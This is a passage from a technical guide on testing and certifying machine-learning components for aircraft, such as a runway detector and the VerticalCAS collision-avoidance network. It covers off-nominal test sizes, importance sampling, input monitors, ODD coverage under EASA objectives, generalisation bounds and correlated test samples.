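for 95% confidence. That is 29 tests for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. A team that wants to allow one failure at the 5% limit needs 93. With 59 tests in each of the 457 cells above, the car-camera set would hold about 27,000 pictures, which is feasible with a simulator but not with real scratches.

Digital filters make it easy to produce large test sets, but the number of pictures can then exaggerate the evidence. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied five filters, at three severity levels each, to 2,212 synthetic test pictures from LARD, the open runway dataset. This produced 33,180 pictures of only 79 runways. Reusing pictures helps when comparing filters, because everything except the filter stays the same. But if the detector has trouble with one runway's surroundings,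 that runway will lower the score for all 15 combinations of filter and severity.

### Reporting each cause and severity separately

The same experiment shows why averages are a bad way to report off-nominal results. Dario and colleagues trained a small detector on clean synthetic pictures. They counted a test picture as an error if the detector missed the runway, drew a box that overlapped the runway too little, or drew a box somewhere else. The error rate on clean pictures was 20.2%. They then added a monitor that measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects the picture if any value is extreme compared with the training pictures.

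| Filter | Pictures with errors (small / medium / large severity) | Pictures with errors that the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28.1% / 45.1% / 60.5% | 4.3% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Defocus blur | 24.6% / 42.1% / 61.6% | 17.3% / 0% / 0% |
| Fog | 24.2% / 26.1% / 29.3% | 15.3% / 6.2% / 1.2% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% / 38.6% / 40.7% | 22.0% / 32.7% / 12.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.9% / 60.0% / 81.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

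Errors got past the monitor on 32.7% of pictures with medium frosted blur, the worst of the 15 cells in the table, but the average over all 15 was only about 7.5%. The figure for clean pictures was 16.1%, so judging by the average alone, the monitored detector would seem safer when something is wrong with the picture. A team that tested only small and large severities would have missed the frosted blur result.

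The average is low mainly because the monitor rejected so much. With small Gaussian noise, it rejected 99.8% of pictures, although the detector was right on 68% of them. A useful report therefore gives separate figures in each cell for the dangerous outputs that got through and the good outputs that the system rejected.

Severity levels are also not comparable between causes. The heaviest fog degraded the detector's performance less than the lightest noise did, so a claim that the detector "withstands level 3" would mean little without the name of the filter.

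Mixing these results with nominal ones would be even worse, because the team chose the number of off-nominal pictures and could lower any combined failure rate by adding nominal ones.

### Where the inputs come from

Field incidents are the most realistic source of off-nominal inputs, but they are rare, and records cover only those that somebody noticed. They are best for finding causes to add to the list and for checking the other sources.

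In fault injection, testers cause faults deliberately, either physically, by spraying water on the lens or loosening a connector, or in software, by flipping bits in a stored picture. Physical injection is slower but includes the camera's reaction. For example, a real camera facing a bright sun shortens its exposure, which may leave the runway too dark to see, whereas a filter that brightens a finished picture leaves the runway pale but visible.

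A simulator can set the severity of an off-nominal condition exactly and produce inputs that nobody would collect in flight. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, used the flight simulator X-Plane to test a runway detector on approaches that would be dangerous in a real aircraft.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews several methods for generating images close to the edge of the training data. One combines a captioning model, a vision-language model and an image generator to make images that are close in meaning to the training images but different from them. These images are harder to reject than random noise, so they make a more informative test.

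Artificial inputs should make the component fail as often, and in the same ways, as real inputs of the same severity. A realistic appearance is only weak evidence that they do. The team can check by physically recreating a few cells and comparing the failures. If the detector gives misleading outputs on 1% of simulated pictures and 6% of real ones at 25 mm of rain per hour, the simulated pictures are too easy. Durand and colleagues suggest choosing the flight tests for this comparison from the points their simulated search has already identified, which lie near the boundary between success and failure.

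For most published results, nobody has made the comparison. Dario and colleagues excluded LARD's real images because they had trained the detector only on synthetic ones, so their figures apply only to artificial fog on synthetic images of runways. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that there are still no rigorous methods for translating a simulator's fidelity into a measurable safety risk.

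The software that makes artificial inputs can also leave traces in them. If every off-nominal picture has been through a fog filter and no nominal picture has, a rejection detector may learn to recognise the filter's rounding errors. Testers can check for this by running nominal pictures through the same software with the fog set to zero and confirming that the detector accepts them.

### Importance sampling

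The results so far are failure rates within cells, but safety engineers also want one overall failure probability to compare with a limit such as 1 in 10,000 approaches. Showing by random sampling that the probability is below that limit would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Importance sampling needs far fewer because testers sample rare cases more often than they occur, then weight each failure to correct for this.

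The reweighting of the taxi camera's three conditions was a simple form of the same idea. Importance sampling extends it to continuous parameters by giving every test its own weight. If $p(x)$ is how likely input $x$ is in service, $q(x)$ is how likely the testers were to draw it, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability from $n$ tests is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

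Moss and colleagues assume that the angle of descent in service follows a normal distribution with a mean of 3° and a standard deviation of 0.5°. If testers instead spread their tests evenly from 1° to 7°, a failure at 3° has a weight of about 4.8 and a failure at 5° only 0.0016. If the detector fails on all approaches steeper than 4.5° and no others, the true failure probability is 0.00135. A random sample of 1,000 approaches from the in-service distribution would estimate this probability with a standard error of 0.00116, nearly as large as the probability itself. An evenly spread sample of the same size has a standard error of 0.00019, and sampling from the in-service distribution would need about 38,000 approaches to match it.

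The ideal $q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to how likely they are in service. Choosing it requires knowing all the failures beforehand, so practical methods search for them. After each round of tests, Moss and colleagues fit a fast statistical model that predicts where the detector fails. They then run new tests where the model is least certain, along the predicted failure boundary, and inside the predicted failure region. For the final estimate, they query this model instead of the detector at 250,000 combinations of angle and distance.

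A search for failures can miss an entire failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with only two parameters and three separate failure regions, in which an existing adaptive method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Even a method that finds every region can become unreliable if its tests match service conditions poorly, because a few tests then carry very large weights and dominate the result (*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, 2025).

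The estimate also depends on $p$, which may be little more than a guess. Durand and colleagues, using the same method for the same kind of detector, assume a standard deviation of 0.3° for the descent angle instead of 0.5°. This lowers the share of approaches steeper than 4.5° from 1 in 740 to 1 in 3.5 million. A detector that fails only on those approaches would exceed the limit of 1 in 10,000 if the standard deviation is 0.5°, but meet it easily if it is 0.3°. Moss and colleagues note that flight records could supply better distributions, which is true for descent angles.

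The frequency of some inputs can't be estimated from records. An attacker who discovers that a projected pattern works may use it every day, however rare it was before. A fault in a new camera has no history, and nobody can weight a cause they haven't thought of. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues describe the ODD as an operational profile without an explicit distribution. Covering it fully does not by itself quantify the remaining risk.

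Sometimes an upper limit on how often a rare condition occurs is enough. If maintenance records show that lenses crack on fewer than one approach in 10,000, and tests show that the detector fails on less than 5% of approaches with a cracked lens, cracks add at most 5 failures per million approaches. For hostile inputs, the team can leave out the overall probability of failure and require the detector to pass its tests assuming an attack occurs.

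Without weights, it is also hard to decide which failures to fix first. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. An off-nominal test set may reveal many such failures. Hazard analysis can still justify fixing one whose effect would be severe.

### Testing the detector that rejects inputs

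Hodge and colleagues recommend giving the part that rejects inputs a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

Even good-looking figures can disappoint in service. Take an invented rejection detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of nominal pictures and misses 5% of off-nominal ones, and suppose that one picture in 1,000 is off-nominal. Out of 100,000 pictures:

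| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 off-nominal pictures | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 nominal pictures | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. As with the taxi camera's warnings, that share depends on the mix of pictures. A test report should therefore give the two error rates and use them to calculate the share of correct alarms for the mix expected in service. If that mix is unknown, the report can give the share for several plausible mixes.

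Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what an alarm does. If it only blanks the display for a fraction of a second, pilots may not mind. But false alarms also count against the nominal requirements. A network that reports the runway in 95.5% of nominal pictures meets its 95% requirement. If the rejection detector then discards 1% of those pictures, the constituent reports the runway in only about 94.5% of them and fails the requirement.

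Real monitors can perform much worse than the invented one. Dario and colleagues combined their picture monitor with two others, one that checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD and one that checks for unusual values inside the network. On the clean test set, the three together caught about half of the detector's errors but rejected good outputs on 31% of all pictures. The researchers consider this availability too low for safety-critical use.

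An alarm can also be correct but unnecessary because, as Hodge and colleagues stress, an unfamiliar input is not always unsafe and a network may handle it well. Testers should therefore record whether the detector flagged each off-nominal picture and whether the network would have been wrong about it.

### Anomalies that nobody listed

One objection to this procedure is that it starts from a list of off-nominal conditions. If developers tune a rejection detector on water, dead pixels and heavy rain, it may learn to recognise only those three conditions and miss a spider's web. The test set comes from the same list, so it won't reveal the problem.

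Developers can tune the detector on nominal inputs alone, so that it rejects whatever differs from them. According to Hodge and colleagues, detectors trained on labelled anomalies tend to perform better, but those trained only on nominal inputs can flag anomalies that nobody anticipated. Dario and colleagues tuned their picture monitor on nominal inputs alone. It rejected 19.4% of pictures under medium frosted blur, almost the same as the 19.1% it rejected when nothing was wrong. Apparently this blur barely changes the four properties that the monitor measures. Leaving anomalies out of the tuning removes one bias, but the developers still have to choose what to measure.

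A better reply is to hold out one cause at a time. The team tunes the detector without any pictures of water, tests it on water, and then repeats this for each of the other causes. This measures performance on kinds of anomaly that were not used in tuning. The sample is small, though, because its size is the number of causes rather than the number of pictures. If a detector passes on all ten of ten held-out causes, the team can be 95% confident only that it would pass on more than 74% of similar ones. The unlisted causes may not be similar, since engineers tend to list the ones that are easy to imagine.

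The third reply is to check the output against something that does not depend on the image. The runway detector's comparison program can catch a badly misplaced outline whether the cause was water, a spider's web or something nobody has seen before. The program needs a sound position from satellite navigation, so the team's list of combinations should include jamming combined with a dirty lens.

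## When does a test set cover the operational design domain?

A team could keep adding combinations to a test set indefinitely: jamming with a dirty lens, then jamming with a dirty lens in low sun. To decide when to stop, engineers measure coverage, the share of some list that the tests have reached. For learned components, they use at least four different lists:

| What engineers count | Covered if | What full coverage leaves open |
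|---|---|---|
| Requirements | At least one test case traces to the requirement | Whether there are enough tests, and whether a requirement is missing |
| Cells of the ODD | At least one test input lies in the cell | How the component performs on other inputs in the cell |
| Combinations of two or three parameters | Each combination of their ranges occurs in at least one test | Failures that need more parameters at once |
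| Internal activations | At least one test input activates the unit or produces the pattern | Whether the output was right |

Requirements coverage is the easiest to reach. A single photograph of a runway beside a taxiway covers N3, the requirement that the runway detector not outline the taxiway. In conventional software, structural coverage compensates for how few tests requirements coverage can demand, but for a learned component engineers mostly look for gaps in the inputs instead.

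### Counting cells

As one way to check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each operating parameter into ranges, or bins. Two parameters with five bins each make a grid of 25 squares, and a third turns it into 125 cubes. With more parameters the cells are called hypercubes, and the team counts the data points in each. Ten parameters with five bins each make

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

cells. The 1,000 approaches in the runway detector's nominal test set could fill at most 0.01% of them. If a simulator drew inputs evenly at random, it would need about 160 million to fill every cell, because the last few empty ones are hard to hit.

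The count is much smaller if the team looks at only two parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, which makes 1,125 cells. Each picture fills 45 cells, one for each pair, so 50 well-chosen pictures can fill them all.

| Parameters combined | Cells | Lower limit on tests, 1 per cell | Lower limit on tests, 59 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 295 |
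| 2 | 1,125 | 25 | 1,475 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 | 7,375 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 576,171,875 |

With one test per cell, covering all pairs or all triples of ten parameters takes more tests than the limit, because some combinations inevitably repeat. The last column matters because one test per cell is very weak evidence. If the component passes that test, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 95% of the inputs in that cell. After 59 tests with no failures, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 5%.

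The team should not demand a perfect result in every cell, though. With 59 tests per cell, a detector that misleads on 1% of pictures everywhere, as N1 allows, would fail at least once in about 45% of cells. A failure in one cell is a reason to run more tests there before rejecting the detector.

### What EASA asks for

Several of EASA's objectives require coverage of the ODD, but not all in the same sense. Under LM-16, the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete, which includes evaluating its performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". IMP-12 sets the same requirement for the constituent. EASA does not say how many bins each parameter needs or how many tests each pair of bins needs. It also does not say whether the applicant must report a separate result for each pair, so an average over a test set that contains every pair might be acceptable.

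LM-16 is stricter about stability, the property that similar inputs give similar outputs. It requires the applicant to cover the whole ODD, as LM-12 also does. This may be because testers can check stability by comparing two outputs of the same network, without labelling anything, and so can run far more tests. Even so, nobody can collect real pictures for 9.8 million cells.

Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". The applicant can start this check early, but can finish it only after verifying the model on the aircraft's computer. EASA does not specify what level is necessary, and research groups have begun to propose their own levels.

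### A failure that pairs miss

Suppose the runway detector fails when the runway is wet, the sun is low and the aircraft is flying towards it. Glare then hides the runway's edges, and the network outlines the bright strip instead. Any two of these conditions without the third are harmless. Four tests cover every pair:

| Runway | Sun | Position of sun | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | High | Behind | Correct |
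| Dry | Low | Ahead | Correct |
| Wet | High | Ahead | Correct |
| Wet | Low | Behind | Correct |

Pairwise coverage is 100%, and the detector has passed every test. The dangerous combination is one of the four that are missing.

The gap widens with more bins. Three parameters with five bins each have 125 combinations, and a set of 50 pictures can contain at most 50 of them. The set therefore leaves at least 60% of the combinations of any three parameters untested, even though it covers all pairs.

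Real approaches may not reveal the failure either. If the combination occurs on one approach in 1,000, a nominal set of 1,000 approaches has a 37% chance of missing it. If the set includes it once, the detector still passes, because N1 allows up to four misleading outlines in that set. A few hundred simulated pictures might be enough to cover all triples, which would catch the failure, at least if the bins isolate the glare. Covering all pairs is therefore better treated as a minimum.

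### Combinatorial tests by an independent team

Selecting tests by combination suits testers who work independently of the developers, because they need only the ODD and can treat the component as a black box, without looking at its weights or training data. This independence is valuable because developers who take test and training pictures from the same collection may have the same gap in both.

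Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, tried combinatorial selection on a detector of everyday objects. They described photographs by whether and how people, vehicles, outdoor objects and accessories appeared in them. They then chose test sets containing every combination of two, three or four properties, and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. The results from the combinatorial sets did not match the developers' quality figures. The more properties they combined, the less the test sets resembled the original data.

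A second experiment used a network that classifies pedestrians' attributes, for which the developers' accuracy figure was about 95.5%. Selecting test pictures evenly across combinations of attributes again gave a clearly different figure. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer to the developers' figure, and also modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. Wiesbrock and Großmann took the test pictures from the training data, so the experiment shows how selection changes the score but not how well the network handles new pictures.

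They conclude that combinatorial testing can never reproduce a developer's quality figures. This is true of a plain average, because combinatorial selection gives rare combinations too much weight, but testers can reweight the results if they know how often each combination occurs. The experiments also didn't compare how many kinds of failure each selection found, although finding different kinds of failure is the main reason to test combinations. A team can use a combinatorial set to look for failures and calculate the overall failure rate separately.

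### Covering every combination

Stefani and colleagues set a much stricter standard than pairs: at least one test in every feasible and relevant combination of all the parameters. Their method for making this manageable has five steps:

1. Group related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Find dependencies between parameters, and separate those that follow from physics from those that only show up as patterns in data.
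3. Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical to safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower bins where a small change matters more.
5. Count the filled cells, list the empty ones, and turn that list into new scenarios.

They applied it to VerticalCAS, the experimental collision-avoidance network, using 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. There were only five parameters, so they didn't need to group them.

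| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0–60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins make 55,296,000 cells. Reducing two parameters to one bin each leaves 192,000, of which the simulations had filled 6,455, or 3.36%.

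The researchers then removed cells in two ways. In their simulations the other aircraft flies level, so the altitude gap cannot close faster than the aircraft's own maximum vertical speed. They count a gap of 100 feet or less as a near collision, which means that with $\tau$ seconds left, only gaps of up to

$$100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau \text{ feet}$$

matter. With six seconds left, for example, the limit is 420 feet. After about 26 seconds, the formula allows the full range of 1,500 feet. They also removed every cell in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, of which the simulations had filled 2,001, or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the filled cells were in the regions that the researchers had removed.

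The low coverage is unsurprising, since nobody had designed the simulations to fill a grid. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells, though Stefani and colleagues have not yet run the scenarios needed to fill them.

The low figure is also more informative than separate counts for each parameter. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such separate counts, apparently for the same VerticalCAS data but with somewhat different ranges. The simulations had filled all the bins for time, about 90% of those for relative altitude and 64% of those for the aircraft's own vertical speed. Most of the relative altitudes were within 500 feet of zero, so their distribution was far from the target even though nearly all the bins were filled.

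### Which cells can be left out?

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. The altitude limit supports this claim well because it holds whatever the network advises, as long as the other aircraft flies level. If both aircraft could change altitude at full speed, the altitude gap could close twice as fast, and the reduction would remove fewer cells.

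Removing cells where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to justify. Suppose one aircraft is below the other and descending. The encounter is safe if nobody intervenes, but a faulty network might tell the lower aircraft's pilot to climb. Testing cells like this would show whether the system can turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, so they belong in the test set.

The largest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, is also the least well justified. The network receives the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as inputs, and its output can depend on both. With only one bin for each, tests could fill every cell in the grid without including any in which the other aircraft climbs.

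Cells that really are impossible have to be removed, or the coverage figure will be misleading. The runway detector works at distances of 300 to 3,000 metres, with a lateral offset of up to 5% of the distance. If the team divides distance into five bins and offset into five bins of 30 metres, six of the 25 squares lie entirely outside the ODD, so coverage of that pair could never exceed 76%. With ten parameters, those six squares account for about 2.3 million cells of the full grid. In this case, the team can make every square feasible by recording the offset as a percentage of distance.

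Patterns in data are a weaker basis for leaving cells out. If all the recorded fog comes from one airport with a long runway, fog and short runways will never occur together in the data, though they can in service. Statistical models of such dependencies don't reduce the number of cells by themselves. Stefani and colleagues did not need these models for VerticalCAS, but for larger ODDs they suggest using them to decide which empty cells to fill first or, if the certification authority agrees, to leave out very unlikely combinations.

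### How wide should a bin be?

A coverage percentage means little without the bin widths. Halving the bin widths for the three remaining VerticalCAS parameters would increase the number of cells from 192,000 to 1,536,000, and the same data would fill a smaller share of them. With one bin per parameter, a single test would give 100% coverage. The team therefore has to fix the bin widths before measuring coverage.

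For relative altitude, Stefani and colleagues chose bins of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. Camera inputs often have no comparable physical reference for setting the size of a cell. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a statistical criterion, the uniformity hypothesis, under which a cell is repeatedly divided until every input in it has the same probability of failure. These cells replace the equivalence classes used to test ordinary software.

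In practice, nobody can be sure that they have reached that point. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concedes that testers can hardly define such a division systematically and recommends making the cells as fine as possible. However, finer cells each hold fewer tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5% in a single cell to within half a percentage point takes 9,326 tests, even with a 20% risk of error in either direction.

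A team can at least look for signs that a cell is too wide. Suppose the runway detector fails on 10 of the 200 pictures in one cell, a rate of 5%. If sorting the pictures by surface shows that it failed on 9 of 50 with concrete runways (18%) and 1 of 150 with asphalt ones (0.7%), surface should become a parameter.

Stefani and colleagues accept that filling a cell does not show that the network behaves correctly there. They compare filling a cell to running the faulty code in ordinary software, which is only the first of three conditions for finding a fault. The fault must also corrupt the program's state, and the corruption must reach the output.

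### Conditions missing from the grid

Choosing different bins does not help if a parameter was never listed. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) gives an example from a network that marks railway tracks in pictures. The researchers counted pairs of labels, such as weather and nearby objects, and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs (99.7%) in the pictures. But the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so this coverage figure did not account for fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test pictures, the network's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. The score is the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by their combined area and averaged over the types of object.

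Measuring how much recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenarios can reveal some of these gaps. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on route planners, describes this metric, which de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated driving along with a metric for the share of the ODD that recorded scenarios cover, as in the methods above. If 4% of recordings fit no category, for example, the catalogue is incomplete. The check works only if the people sorting the recordings don't force unmatched ones into an existing category, such as by labelling fog as "cloudy".

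### Coverage inside the network

When the list is incomplete, another option is to measure coverage of the network itself. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. Wiesbrock and Großmann describe it as a variant of statement coverage. Some later versions also measure how strongly a unit responds. Others, modeled on modified condition/decision coverage, check whether simple features in one layer combine to produce complex ones in the next.

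Basic neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy. If a unit is active on 10% of pictures, a random set of 50 has a 99.5% chance of activating it at least once. A test set of that size is far too small to support N1, yet adding thousands more pictures would hardly change its neuron coverage. A measure that counts activation patterns across several units is harder to satisfy, but many of those patterns may never occur with real inputs.

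Sahu and Carlan ran into this difficulty with a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.3% of the signs in the original test set. They then created synthetic pictures to produce the pairs of activations that the test set lacked, and the network missed 98.3% of the signs in these. They count the new pictures as a success because they judge new test data by whether it lowers the network's score. But pictures in which nobody could recognise a stop sign would lower the score too. The result is evidence against the network only if people can still recognise the signs and such pictures could occur in service.

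The same experiments also show that activations carry some information about where this network fails. Artificial snow raised the share of missed signs to 32.6%. A monitor that rejected pictures with unfamiliar activation patterns reduced this to 7.9% among the pictures it let through. The monitor helped much less against deliberately manipulated pictures, where false detections of stop signs fell only from about 26% to 22%. Sahu and Carlan don't report how many good pictures the monitor rejected to achieve these reductions.

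Wiesbrock accepts that activation measures can point to systematic errors, but argues that they do not establish how well a system works in its intended environment. Stefani and colleagues see coverage of inputs and of internal representations as complementary, because activations can be nearly the same for inputs in different cells and very different for inputs in the same cell. In the second case, testers could group the cell's inputs by their activations and split the cell if the network fails more often on one group than on another.

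## How far does a test result carry over to unseen inputs?

Even a test set that fills every required cell contains only a tiny share of the inputs a component will receive in service. If the runway detector gives a misleading outline on 4 of 1,000 test pictures, the safety engineers need to know how much higher the rate could be on pictures outside the test set.

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error rate on its training data and its expected error rate in operation:

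$$G(f, D) = \left|\,E_{\text{out}}(f) - E_{\text{in}}(f, D)\,\right|$$

A network that has memorised its training data might make no errors on that data but get 20% of new pictures wrong.

Under objective LM-04, the applicant provides a bound on this gap, using a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small probability $\delta$. The gap must stay below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of more than $1-\delta$, where the probability accounts for random variation in which data are collected. Under LM-14, the applicant checks the bound against the test set. LM-09, which covers measuring performance on the test set, also requires the applicant to explain any difference between the metrics used there and those used for the bound. For instance, a bound on the share of mislabelled pixels would be of little use for estimating the share of misleading outlines.

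### The VC bound

EASA's example of a bound goes back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of models is. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines on a flat surface have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate the three corners of a triangle into any two groups, but no set of four points allows every grouping.

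The term $d\ln(2n/d)$ accounts for the model's flexibility, and $\ln(1/\delta)$ accounts for the required confidence. More data shrinks the effect of both on the gap. For a straight line trained on 10,000 examples, the gap is below 5.6 percentage points with 99% confidence.

A neural network's VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to its number of weights. If the VC dimension $d$ and the number of training pictures $n$ are both one million, the bound is 83 percentage points. Reducing it to one point at the same $d$ would take about 124 billion training pictures. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every distribution of inputs and every model in the family, including models that have memorised random labels.

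EASA concludes that such bounds are often too large to be useful for big networks, though it does not rule out sharper ones in the near future. Without sharper bounds, LM-14 is a weak check. If a network makes no training errors, a test error of either 5% or 80% would confirm an 83-point bound.

### Newer bounds

Research since then has produced much tighter bounds, but also some misleading ones. The final report of EASA's *MLEAP* project (2024) warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network that scored best on such a measure could end up with the one that generalises worst.

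One newer approach bounds the error of a simpler surrogate model and then measures how often the network disagrees with it. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the two rates gives an upper limit on the network's error. Counting disagreements doesn't require labeled data. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, applied this to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had a test error of 5.8%. The bound was 17.4% with 99% confidence, compared with $3.8 \times 10^{21}$ percent for a bound based on weight sizes.

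Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 12.4% for a network with a test error of 4.3%. They divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. Their surrogate classifies each held-out picture by finding the training pictures that look most similar in the network's last hidden layer. They then add up three rates:

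| What they measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Surrogate's errors on the held-out pictures | 5.7% |
| Disagreement between the surrogate and the network trained on four parts | 1.8% |
| Disagreement between that network and the one trained on all five | 1.2% |

These come to 8.7%, and allowances for sampling error make up the rest. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best bound was 44.6% for a test error of 19.4%.

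Both methods work well largely because they use held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues got their tightest result from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. Göring and colleagues measured the last disagreement rate on CIFAR-10's 10,000 standard test pictures, ignoring the labels. Testing the network on the same pictures with their labels shows directly, at the same 95% confidence, that its error is below 4.7%. The methods' bounds are therefore most useful when labels are scarce, or for finding out why a network generalises badly.

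Bounds for language models are still barely informative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of classical bounds mainly to the models' immense number of parameters. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts internal features instead of parameters and bounds the loss of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, at 14.8 bits. The measured loss is 7.4 bits, and guessing evenly among the words and word fragments in its vocabulary would give 15.6 bits.

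### A bound from an independent test set

EASA's alternative is to obtain the bound during testing, where it does not depend on the model's complexity. This requires a large test set, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the size needed.

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the component is wrong on picture $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ be the true error rate and $\hat{p}$ the measured one. For any positive $\lambda$,

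$$P(\hat{p} - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{n} E\!\left[e^{\lambda (X_i - p)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}.$$

The first step uses the independence of the pictures, which allows the expected values to be multiplied. The second uses the fact that each $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest when $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the total probability is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

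$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The team needs 26,492 independent pictures to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of how many weights the network has. Estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point takes a hundred times as many pictures, or about 2.65 million.

The formula is useful for planning because it doesn't require knowing the error rate in advance, but it overestimates the uncertainty when errors are rare. For example, if the component is wrong on 265 of the 26,492 pictures, an exact binomial calculation puts the true rate within about 0.16 percentage points of 1%.

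A team that expects no failures can use the formula from the off-nominal tests, $(1-r)^n \le 0.05$. With 95% confidence, 2,995 pictures without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 pictures. The team has to choose the plan before testing, because a team that extends the test whenever it sees a failure has more than a 5% chance of passing a bad component.

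### When the pictures are not independent

Suppose a team records 300 frames on each of 100 approaches. It has 30,000 frames, but if glare spoils one of them, it has probably spoiled its neighbours too. With $k$ approaches, $m$ frames per approach and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors on the same approach, the frames are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, that is about 970. Such a correlation is easy to overlook. If the detector is wrong on 1% of frames overall, it means that after one error, any other frame from the same approach has about an 11% chance of being wrong.

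Recording ten times as many frames per approach would raise the figure only from 970 to 997. Flying 200 approaches and keeping 150 frames from each would raise it to almost 1,900 without increasing the total number of frames.

If none of the 30,000 frames contains an error, the test supports an error rate of only about 1 in 320, because the frames are correlated and count as about 970 independent ones. Treating all 30,000 as independent would give 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 320 figure is itself uncertain, because a test without errors can't show how errors cluster. The team has to estimate the correlation from other data, such as errors made during development. A more cautious team would count whole approaches. One hundred approaches without an error show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3% of approaches contain an error.

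EASA asks for independent sampling but gives no formula for discounting correlated samples. This gap also affects the runway detector, because requirement D1 allows only one picture per approach but sets no minimum number of airports. If 1,000 approaches come from 20 airports, 50 from each, and errors at the same airport have a correlation of 0.05, the pictures provide about as much evidence as 290 independent ones. Even if none of them produced a misleading outline, that would be slightly too few to support the 1% limit in N1, which requires 299 independent pictures.

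### When the team tests again

EASA warns that a test set also loses value when developers use its results to guide their work. If a team corrects the data or changes the training settings after a disappointing test, it may have to create a new independent test set. EASA does not say when this becomes necessary, and it depends on what the developers have learned from the test.

If the team learns only that its model failed, the damage is limited because the test pictures have had no other influence on the next model. The team can then allow for repeated attempts by dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts planned. For 20 attempts, Hoeffding's formula requires 41,471 pictures instead of 26,492.

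Showing developers the pictures that a model failed on makes the test set much less reliable for later tests than showing them only the score. They can add those pictures to the training data, and the next model may then get them right without improving on any others. Correcting for the number of attempts can't fix this. But somebody has to examine the failures to find out what went wrong, so developers often need a new test set after a failed test.

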